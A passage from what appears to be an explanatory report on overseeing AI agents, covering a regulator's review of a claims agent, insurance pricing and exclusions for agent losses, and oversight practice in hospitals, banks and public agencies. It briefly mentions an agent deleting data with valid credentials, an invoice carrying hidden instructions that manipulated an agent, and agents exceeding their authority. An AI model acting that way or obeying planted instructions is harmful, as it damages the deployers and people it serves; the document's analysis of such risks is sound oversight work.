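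| What the examiner wants to know | What the insurer can show her |
|---|---|
| What the agent does | Each action, marked as support, augmentation or automation, with the number of claims per month |
| What limits it has | The £500 cap, and a log of the payment service blocking a test payment of £501 |
| How the insurer tested it | The number of held-out claims, the failures, the failure rate the test rules out, and who ran it |
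| Whether human review works | Handlers' training, time per claim, overrides, and the share of inserted errors they caught |
| What has changed | Every version of the model, instructions and tools, with the tests that followed each change |
| How it supervises suppliers | Contract terms on notice of changes and access to logs, and the notices received |
| What happens to claimants | Audited error rates for payments and refusals, appeals, complaints, withdrawals and delays |
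| Whether it can stop the agent | The record of a rehearsed pause, with the time it took |

Under Version 7.0, examiners can now ask whether validation is independent of development, so it matters more who ran the tests. They can also ask which changes trigger new approval or testing, and the insurer could answer with the change plan it wrote for its search tool. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators want to see change histories and to know whether a company can audit and explain an outcome.

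Exhibit B in version 5.0 includes a question about whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced the system. If the insurer halved the number of handlers, the examiner has good reason to ask how long those who remain spend on each review, and who would process 330 claims a day if the system were paused.

Some of the best evidence comes from individual claims. An article in Coverager by a supplier's chief executive recommends keeping the information the system received, the policy documents it could consult, its draft letter, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. The advice is sound, although the writer has a commercial interest. With those records and the trajectory, the examiner can follow a refusal from the claimant's first message to the handler's decision and see whether anyone read the exception to the clause.

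She should choose the refusals at random herself, because the insurer would naturally pick ones with complete records. If one refusal in ten has missing records, a sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

The insurer's file should include the search-tool fault that cost 72 claimants their money, how staff found it, what they changed and proof that the claimants received their payments. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a month will make some mistakes, so a file that lists none would suggest that nobody had looked for them.

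## Insurers that cover losses caused by agents

The motor insurer could also show its file to an underwriter that might cover the agent's errors. To set a price, the underwriter needs to estimate how often losses will happen (frequency) and how much each will cost (severity).

Suppose the agent handles 120,000 claims a year, one in 1,000 leads to a loss that the policy would cover, and the average loss is £1,500. The expected loss is then £180,000 a year. If the underwriter needs 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, the premium in pounds is

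$$\frac{120{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 1{,}500}{1 - 0.4} = 300{,}000$$

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a similar formula, with adjustments for the system's design, the industry it is used in, and the chance that many customers have losses at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in this market. The formula is plausible, but the numbers it requires are hard to find.

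### Why agents are hard to price

Underwriters have little history of AI losses to work from. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI, so insurers record the losses as ordinary cyber or professional claims. Many lawsuits also end in private settlements.

Public data are little help in estimating the frequency or severity of losses. AIUC estimates that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of AI grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues admit that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the largest claims seem to be growing. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over an AI search summary that allegedly described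 a nonexistent lawsuit against the company.

A test can partly replace loss history, but it leaves a wide range of possible prices. If the motor insurer's agent handles 3,000 test claims without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 1,000, which gives the £300,000 premium. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a fair premium would be £30,000. A deployer that knows its agent is that good won't pay £300,000, but one with a worse agent may. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can leave the underwriter with mostly bad risks.

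The agent also changes while the policy is in force, and thousands of other customers may use the same model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of business use of AI models, according to Trout and colleagues.

### A thousand policies and one shared fault

Suppose an underwriter sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a £100,000 loss. It expects ten losses a year, or £1 million. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 losses will occur less than once every 600 years on average. If one shared fault causes them all, the underwriter will have no losses in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 losses in the remaining year.

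| Cause of the losses | Average per year | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 | About 10 | More than 20, less than once in 600 years |
| Mostly independent, with a rare shared fault | 10 | About 9 | At least 1,000, once in 1,000 years |
| One shared fault | 10 | None | 1,000, once in 100 years |

The average is the same in every row, but with a shared fault the underwriter needs £100 million for the bad year instead of about £2 million. Selling more policies makes independent losses more predictable but makes a shared loss larger. Past results can also mislead the underwriter, because with one shared fault there is a 90% chance of ten years without a loss, during which the business will look extremely profitable.

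Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from one AI provider's error. The table shows an extreme case, since a faulty model would not harm every customer. Deployers give their agents different tools and permissions, and many developers keep a backup model from another provider. But an underwriter would need to know which customers share a model, and Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically.

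For now, underwriters mostly limit how much they pay and exclude large failures at model providers. This exclusion is hard to apply. For example, the motor insurer's faulty search tool caused most of the wrongful refusals under one clause, but the model also occasionally misread the full text. Without the trajectories and a way to rerun them, the underwriter and the motor insurer could argue for months about which losses the policy covers.

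### Policies that don't mention AI

*Silent cover* is cover under an older policy that neither includes nor excludes AI. The motor insurer might expect its professional liability policy to pay if the agent gives a customer bad advice, because the policy covers bad advice and doesn't specify who or what gives it. Newsmax mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

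Cyber policies may not cover losses caused by agents, because they are often written for losses caused by an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the PocketOS deletion as an example. The agent had valid credentials and nobody broke in, so there may have been no event that a standard cyber policy covers. The invoice with hidden instructions is a harder case, because an outsider manipulated the agent, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as unauthorised access. Some cyber insurers now add explicit cover for AI, often with a low limit. For example, a customer with $5 million of cover might receive at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

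Insurers that provide silent cover usually do little testing of the agent. Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* describes two approaches. At-Bay deliberately does not mention AI in its policies, because it is concerned with whether the customer had a loss. Coalition also has no separate AI policy, but it recommends ten controls, including human oversight and monitoring of models.

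In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, so they don't prove the underwriters wrong, but the difference is a good reason for underwriters to ask customers for test results.

### Exclusions

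In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", which would include the motor insurer's agent. The office is also considering a separate exclusion for agents, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

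CG 40 47 would matter less to the motor insurer than an exclusion in its professional liability policy, since a wrongful refusal rarely injures anyone or damages property. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes Hamilton Select's exclusion for professional claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". That exclusion might apply even if a handler carefully checks a refusal the agent drafted, because the claim still involves generative AI.

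Under these exclusions, the insurer doesn't pay however good the agent is, so they require no testing or monitoring. A deployer gets no insurance benefit from careful supervision, though it has more reason to avoid losses that it must pay for itself. An insurer may file an exclusion without intending to use it soon. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had no plans to implement its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer, so a very broad exclusion may exclude less than it appears to.

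### What the specialists test

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if public material named it or used a description broad enough to include it. They call the result an upper limit on coverage, because a product page can describe more coverage than the contract provides. The same caution applies to the descriptions below.

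**Munich Re** reviews a model and then insures against "unexpected errors in the ongoing performance of AI models". It says the cover suits frequent, small losses. In its example, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the policy pays if the model makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". For a similar policy, the motor insurer would need to know how often its own handlers make each kind of mistake.

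Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, sells cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette reports that the policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target the AI provider and its customer agreed in advance. Someone therefore has to keep measuring accuracy throughout the policy period. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, the cover leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies.

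The contract must also specify how to measure accuracy. Suppose the target is 97% and the motor insurer audits 300 claims a month. An agent whose true accuracy is exactly 97% will miss the target in about 40% of months by chance. Using a larger sample or allowing a margin below the target would prevent many false payouts. The contract should also weight errors by their cost, because a plain accuracy target counts them equally.

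**Armilla** tests models for vulnerabilities before it offers cover, and checks whether the customer's risk management follows international standards. It declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Newsmax's account of Armilla's process mentions no checks after the policy begins. Leung and colleagues say Armilla emphasizes false output and broader AI liability, so its cover may suit a chatbot that invents a refund rule better than a model that slowly becomes less accurate.

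**AIUC** ties insurance to a certificate. Its standard, AIUC-1, combines technical tests with an audit of the company's controls. For example, a company must have safeguards against invented facts and pass outside tests to be certified. Two better-known frameworks, ISO 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, require or recommend testing but set no passing score. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists monitoring, alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person, and outside tests at least every three months. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the model or the cloud service.

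In a 2025 interview with Fortune, AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares the company to the independent bodies that crash-test cars. The comparison is only partly fair because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and does the technical testing, although outside firms such as BSI audit the operational controls. The customer chooses its auditor and which of its systems to certify. AIUC would lose money if it insured bad agents, but it would also lose customers if it failed too many of them. Trout and colleagues argue for standards like AIUC-1 mainly by citing precedents from older industries, such as electrical safety. Comparing losses from certified and uncertified agents that do similar work would give better evidence.

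Other insurers are entering the market, including Cowbell, which has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, available from January 2027. The policy is designed to cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A payment service with enforced limits should prevent those failures, so an underwriter would do well to test the limits before selling the policy.

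### Which test results an underwriter could use

The most useful test result for estimating how often losses will occur is the number of failures on varied held-out claims, reported separately for each kind of serious error. The underwriter also needs the number of claims tested and evidence that the grader notices errors. If people review the agent's work, the share of deliberately inserted errors they catch also affects the price. A public benchmark score may help sort applicants, but it is too general to set a price.

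Misuse tests are better evidence of severity. Trout and colleagues recommend *red teaming*, in which testers try to make an agent do as much damage as possible. If the testers also confirm that the payment service enforces its daily cap, the underwriter knows the most that wrong payments can cost in a day. The underwriter still has to estimate frequency, because the test can't show how often real attackers will try to misuse the agent.

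*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a 2026 paper, similarly proposes pricing cover for an agent from its observable behaviour, deployment context and customer exposure. This makes more sense than using company revenue alone, because a large company may use an agent only to summarise meetings while a small one may let an agent make thousands of payments.

### Why a passed test says little about month eleven

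A policy usually lasts a year, but a passed test is evidence about the system and claims at the start of it. By month eleven, the motor insurer may have a new model, a higher payment limit and more customers who drive on ice. The right answer can also change. A court might settle the ferry clause in the customer's favour, which would make an agent wrong even if it behaves exactly as before. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish changes in the cases a system receives from changes in the correct answers.

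If the motor insurer changes its agent ten times and each change has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. As a condition of cover, the underwriter could require the insurer to report changes promptly and requalify the agent after important ones. But the insurer can't report an update that its supplier makes without telling it, so regular tests are still necessary.

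More frequent testing limits how long a fault can last. A fault that starts at a random time will last six months on average before the next annual test, or six weeks before the next quarterly one. The search-tool fault cost claimants £30,000 a month, so moving from annual to quarterly testing would cut the average loss before the next test from £180,000 to £45,000, assuming the test includes claims with exceptions and catches the fault.

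Continuous monitoring would be faster, and a law firm writing on Mondaq expects insurers to make it a condition of cover. The firm also warns of new disputes over missing logs, slow responses to alerts and faults a customer already knew about. Deployers might then avoid looking for errors, because finding one could endanger their cover. Underwriters can reduce this temptation by promising not to penalise deployers for faults they report and repair quickly.

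### Can insurers make deployers more careful?

Some people expect insurers to become private regulators of AI, as PYMNTS suggests. They argue that insurers pay for the losses, can measure the risk, and can charge careless deployers more or refuse to cover them, so deployers will test and supervise their agents to get cheaper cover. Cyber insurers have faced similar problems for longer, and their experience offers some evidence for each premise.

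Insurers often pay for only a small part of a loss. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured company. Cyber insurers also pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers. This gives the original insurer less reason to check customers carefully, although a reinsurer can require it to do so.

Insurers have become better at measuring cyber risk. Early cyber insurers relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often answered incorrectly and which soon went out of date. Many insurers now scan customers' systems from outside and warn them about weaknesses. As evidence that such efforts work, Trout and colleagues cite *loss ratios*, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims. The best quarter of large cyber insurers averaged 29%, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers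 grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware attacks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the quarters are defined by the loss ratios. Even if every insurer were equally skilled, some would have a lucky year and end up in the best quarter. Low ratios could also come from high prices or from choosing customers who were already safe. A survey of German businesses gives more direct evidence about harm. It found that insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy insurance may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the survey can't show that insurance caused the smaller increase.

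Insurers can vary the price of cover, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. For the motor insurer, 25% off a £300,000 premium would save £75,000 a year, enough to pay for its monthly audit of 300 claims, which costs £36,000 a year. But cutting 2,000 human reviews a month, at £10 each, would save it £240,000 a year. A 25% discount could therefore encourage cheap precautions but not expensive ones. To keep the expensive ones in place, the underwriter would have to make them a condition of cover.

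### Objections and replies

The lack of data is a serious objection, because underwriters can't reward good agents if they can't tell them from bad ones. Insurers could pool their claims records, as US malpractice insurers did for anaesthesia. Researchers used those records to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances probably contributed. Cyber insurers were slower to cooperate, and major ones formed a data-sharing company only in 2021. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives as one reason that competitors also benefit from safety research they haven't paid for.

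Competition can also lower standards. If one underwriter demands quarterly tests and another accepts a two-page form, many deployers will choose the form. Trout and colleagues argue that this happened in cyber insurance, and that insurers might have reduced the damage from ransomware in 2020 and 2021 by requiring multi-factor authentication earlier. They want reinsurers to impose minimum requirements. That could work if enough reinsurers take part, but reinsurers also compete with one another and could face the same pressure to lower standards.

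A deployer may also take less care once an insurer pays for its mistakes, a problem called *moral hazard*. Insurers can respond by making the deployer pay the first part of each loss, monitoring the agent, or refusing to pay after gross negligence. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the reduced care causes. He finds the greatest potential in catastrophic risks to third parties, and much less in small risks and harm from products, where the market already gives companies a reason to be careful.

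Trout's analysis concerns the developers of leading AI models, but it suggests a limited role for insurers in supervising a claims agent. However, market pressure on such an agent is weak, because drivers can't see how well it handles claims until they have an accident. Cyber insurance can also encourage criminals by making ransom payments more likely. Agent cover might avoid this problem, because an agent's honest mistakes aren't caused by attackers who expect an insurer to pay.

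Losses that no policy pays for are the hardest for insurers to control. Of the 100 claimants wrongly refused in the earlier example, 85 never got their money. The underwriter of a liability policy pays nothing if nobody makes a claim, so it has little financial reason to look for those people. It might even prefer that the motor insurer not look for them, since an audit could lead to claims. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, and call for governments to require disclosure. A regulator could require the motor insurer to audit refusals and pay everyone it finds. The hidden losses would then cost the motor insurer and its underwriter money, giving both a reason to prevent them.

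## Hospitals, banks and public agencies

Once someone finds a motor insurer's agent's errors, the insurer can correct many of them by paying claimants what it owes. A hospital often can't reverse a wrong treatment. A benefits office can pay a tenant the money it owes, but it can't restore the flat the tenant lost while waiting. The table compares three typical uses of agents: drafting drug orders in a hospital, making payments at a bank, and helping decide who receives a benefit.

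| | Hospital | Bank | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does an error become visible? | In minutes for an allergic reaction, perhaps years for a missed cancer | In days for a wrong payment, perhaps never for a wrongly refused loan | The claimant sees the lost payment at once, but proving it wrong may take years |
| Can anyone undo it? | Often not, once the patient has taken the drug | Often, if the bank acts before the recipient moves the money | The agency can repay the money but can't reverse an eviction |
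| Who bears it? | The patient | The bank if it must refund the customer, otherwise the customer | The claimant, or taxpayers if the agency pays too much |
| Who may order a stop? | A clinician for her own patient, the hospital's management for everyone | The accountable senior manager, or risk staff with authority to intervene | A senior official or minister, or a court |

Hospital errors are hard to see partly because sick people often get worse anyway. Suppose 2% of patients on a drug develop a complication, and an agent's dosing errors raise that to 2.5%. A hospital would need to compare about 14,000 patients with the agent and 14,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It will find the errors much sooner if a pharmacist checks a random sample of the agent's orders.

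A bank, like the insurer, will usually discover a wrong payment long before a wrongful refusal.

The authority to stop an agent is also divided differently. A doctor can disregard the agent's advice about her own patient, but that doesn't protect patients in other wards. She needs to know whom to call, and that person needs the power to switch the agent off, even at night.

### A live trial in Nairobi

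Some of the best evidence from live care comes from the 2025 primary-care trial mentioned earlier, in which a model looked for mistakes after clinicians had formed their own view. The trial took place at 15 outpatient clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. OpenAI supplied the model and took part in the research. The software read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation for the more serious warnings. It couldn't prescribe or change the record, so it was not an agent, unlike the system that renews prescriptions in Utah.

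The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the warnings across 39,849 visits. The software still ran in the background for clinicians who didn't see the warnings, which is a form of shadow running. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians who saw the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and also fewer treatment errors.

Releasing the software wasn't enough to get this result. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning still active, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then coached clinicians and tracked how they used the software, and the share fell to about 20% among those who could see the warnings. It stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. A hospital that buys the same software but skips the coaching may get much less from it.

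The trial did not show that patients recovered better. About 3.8% of patients in the group with warnings later reported that they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The physicians also judged errors from written notes, so if the warnings prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

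### Tools that no medical regulator approves

The FDA never reviews much of the software that hospitals use. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including scheduling and billing software. It also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

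The hospital then has to do most of the checking itself, although its clinicians are still responsible for the care they give. A large teaching hospital may have a committee of doctors, pharmacists and engineers who can test the tool on local records, but a small rural hospital may have little to go on except the supplier's test results. Those come from other hospitals, where staff may record allergies in a different field, so the tool may perform differently on the rural hospital's records.

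The exclusion for advisory software relies on clinicians being able to check the advice, but the trials of automation bias suggest that many won't notice when it is wrong. A hospital should therefore test whether its clinicians catch errors inserted into the advice, particularly for tools that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

### Validation by people who did not build the model

Banks checked mathematical models long before they had AI agents. In *model validation*, staff who did not build a model look for its faults. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, they examine whether its method and data make sense (*conceptual soundness*) and compare its predictions with what borrowers later did (*outcomes analysis*). Validators need enough authority to delay a launch, and their bonuses should not depend on the launch going ahead.

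Independent testing matters because developers tend to test for the problems they already had in mind. Suppose a bank's developers try a payments agent on 600 cases and find no failures, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.5%. Independent validators then draw 300 cases from the live queue and find nine failures. If the true rate were 0.5%, fewer than one in 30,000 such samples would contain nine or more failures. Either the developers' cases were easier or their grader missed errors. The validators can find out which by regrading the agent's trajectories from the developers' tests.

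In the US, official guidance on model risk management no longer covers AI agents. The three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and leaves out software that only follows fixed rules. If a payments agent uses a statistical fraud score, the guidance therefore covers the score but not the agent that acts on it.

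The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

Although the guidance leaves agents out, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that they remain subject to the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. There is a reasonable case for treating agents separately, because their letters and payments can't be checked against later events the way a default prediction can. But the case for independent testers applies to any system whose developers want to launch it, and validators have less experience with agents than with credit models. A bank would do well to have its validators test agents without waiting for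 new guidance.

### The FCA on human oversight

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also avoids detailed rules for AI. It states on its page about its approach that it does not plan extra regulations and will rely on existing frameworks. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the collection contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The collection applies to tools that a firm buys as well as those it builds.

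The FCA is sceptical of human review as a general remedy. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that manual review can turn into box-ticking and give firms a false sense of comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. A firm that relies heavily on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses the model, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Suppose a bank's reviewers correct the same kind of wrong payee 40 times a month. The review is working, but the bank should still fix the payee search, because a tired reviewer will eventually miss an error.

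The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents. A useful inventory would list each agent's owner, model, tools, permissions and last test, and the person who can stop it. If a supplier announces that it is retiring a model, a bank with 200 agents can then see at once which of them use it. The inventory has to include agents that arrive inside other software, such as a new feature in a customer-service package, because the bank may be running them without anyone there having decided to deploy them.

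Some of the failures the FCA found were basic. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes firms that released AI tools before setting up governance, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

Lewis Silkin gives an example of good practice in which a firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need help from a human adviser. Lewis Silkin also reports a warning against relying too heavily on language models to spot such signs without proper testing. To test such a chatbot, a bank would need conversations with customers who never mention their difficulties directly, and would have to count how many of them the chatbot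 failed to flag.

The case studies show what the FCA approves of, but do not establish that firms following them make fewer errors. A week later, the FCA and the Bank of England published a survey that gives a broader picture of what firms do. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

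Controls on data risks before deployment were more common than continued monitoring and review. For the most important systems from outside suppliers, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Those are a weak basis for trusting an agent, because the supplier has not tested the system as the bank has configured it. The results cover only the firms that took part, and firms with poor controls may have been less willing to answer.

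The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A *near-miss* is an error that someone catches before it does harm, as when a clerk stops a £40,000 payment to the wrong company. Firms have a reason not to report near-misses, because no customer will complain. But if several banks use the same model, reporting one bank's near-miss could warn the others.

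Since November the FCA has been asking firms to prepare for their customers' agents as well. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. They should also consider whether to accept its payment instructions at all. A bank could test its own agent thoroughly and still pay the wrong person because a customer's agent misread an invoice.

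### AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme lets firms try AI in real markets with help from the regulator and a technical partner, Advai. In its feedback statement, the FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, with the first starting work in October 2025 and applications for the second opening in January 2026. According to MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative*, the early projects included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling.

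The FCA promised an evaluation report after about 12 months but does not appear to have published one yet. The October publication uses examples from the programme, but the FCA calls them illustrative, so they are no substitute for an evaluation. A useful evaluation would give the number of cases each firm tested, the errors that appeared only with real customers, and how many firms changed or abandoned their plans. Because the programme has 10 to 20 firms, all volunteers, even that evaluation would be better evidence about how to run a live test than about how reliable AI is across the industry.

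### Agents in public agencies

In public benefits, a close parallel is WISeR, a pilot that Medicare began in six US states in January 2026. Under the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Medicare does not require the software to be an agent, and some of it may be simpler than that.

Only a licensed clinician can turn down a request. The patient's doctor can then resubmit it with more evidence or discuss it with a reviewer, and if Medicare later refuses to pay for the treatment, the ordinary appeals process applies. These are real protections, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for quality, which gives them a financial reason to refuse too many requests. An independent audit of refusals, including those nobody contested, would be a better test of the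 pilot than the savings.

The FCA is planning its own agent, a "market first responder" that will help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the regulator receives about a billion rows of data a day and wants to find market abuse faster and give its staff more time for complex work. The article mentions neither test results nor a way for a firm to contest an alert. If the agent wrongly flagged 1% of the firms each month, 90 firms a month would have to answer questions about something they hadn't done. The FCA could publish the agent's false-alarm rate without revealing how it detects abuse.

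### What failed in Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. The scheme did not involve an AI agent or a language model. If the figures did not match and the person couldn't explain why, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

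The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have hidden her wages. To disprove the debt, she might have had to find payslips from several years earlier.

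The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. One advantage of a fixed rule is that people can find its faults by reading it, as government lawyers did in 2014 when they warned that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Tribunal members later rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed against those decisions nor applied their reasoning to other cases. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

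If staff had obtained the payslips for 100 random debts before the launch, they would probably have seen the problem within weeks. But the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 described a failure of supervision more than of software. The department had removed much of the checking its staff used to do, and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, so the people who could stop the scheme had a strong reason to continue it.

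Each successful appeal cancelled one debt, but the software went on producing others by the same method. An appeal process can therefore work for the people who use it and still fail as a safeguard. An agency that uses an AI agent needs a rule requiring it to search for similar cases whenever it loses an appeal. It also needs someone outside the programme who has the power to suspend it.

### Which practices carry over

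Independent validation also works well in hospitals and public agencies. A hospital can ask a pharmacist from another department to choose the test cases, and a benefits agency can ask its auditors to do so. Registers suit all three sectors. A public agency has reason to publish part of its register, because a claimant who doesn't know that an AI agent helped decide her case can't ask what evidence it used.

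Hospitals have long reported near-misses, and banks and agencies can copy the practice. It depends on staff being able to report an error without being punished, which is harder to arrange than a reporting form. The authority to stop an agent should also belong to someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the agent, as the FCA's advice on control functions and the history of Robodebt both suggest.

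Having a person approve every action may work in a hospital, but it is not practical at a large bank. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day can, at least in principle, consider each drug order. A bank that makes a million payments a day would need 100,000 hours of work to spend six minutes on each, so it has to rely on enforced limits, automated checks and samples. Public agencies also can't count on badly treated people going elsewhere, as bank customers can, because a claimant has only one benefits office.

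The safest thing to do while a person checks a doubtful case also depends on the institution. A bank can usually hold the payment for a day. A hospital deciding on an urgent antibiotic needs a clinician available to take over immediately. A benefits agency should generally keep paying until a person has decided, because withholding the money may be the harm that the check is meant to prevent.

Continuing to pay benefits while the agency reviews an agent's proposal to stop them costs money. Suppose an agent proposes stopping 1,000 people's benefits of £100 a week, it is wrong about 100 of them, and review takes three weeks. Paying everyone during the review costs £300,000, of which £270,000 goes to people who aren't entitled to it. Stopping the payments would leave 100 entitled people without their benefits for three weeks. The agency can reduce the overpayments by reviewing cases faster,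 and may recover some of them later.
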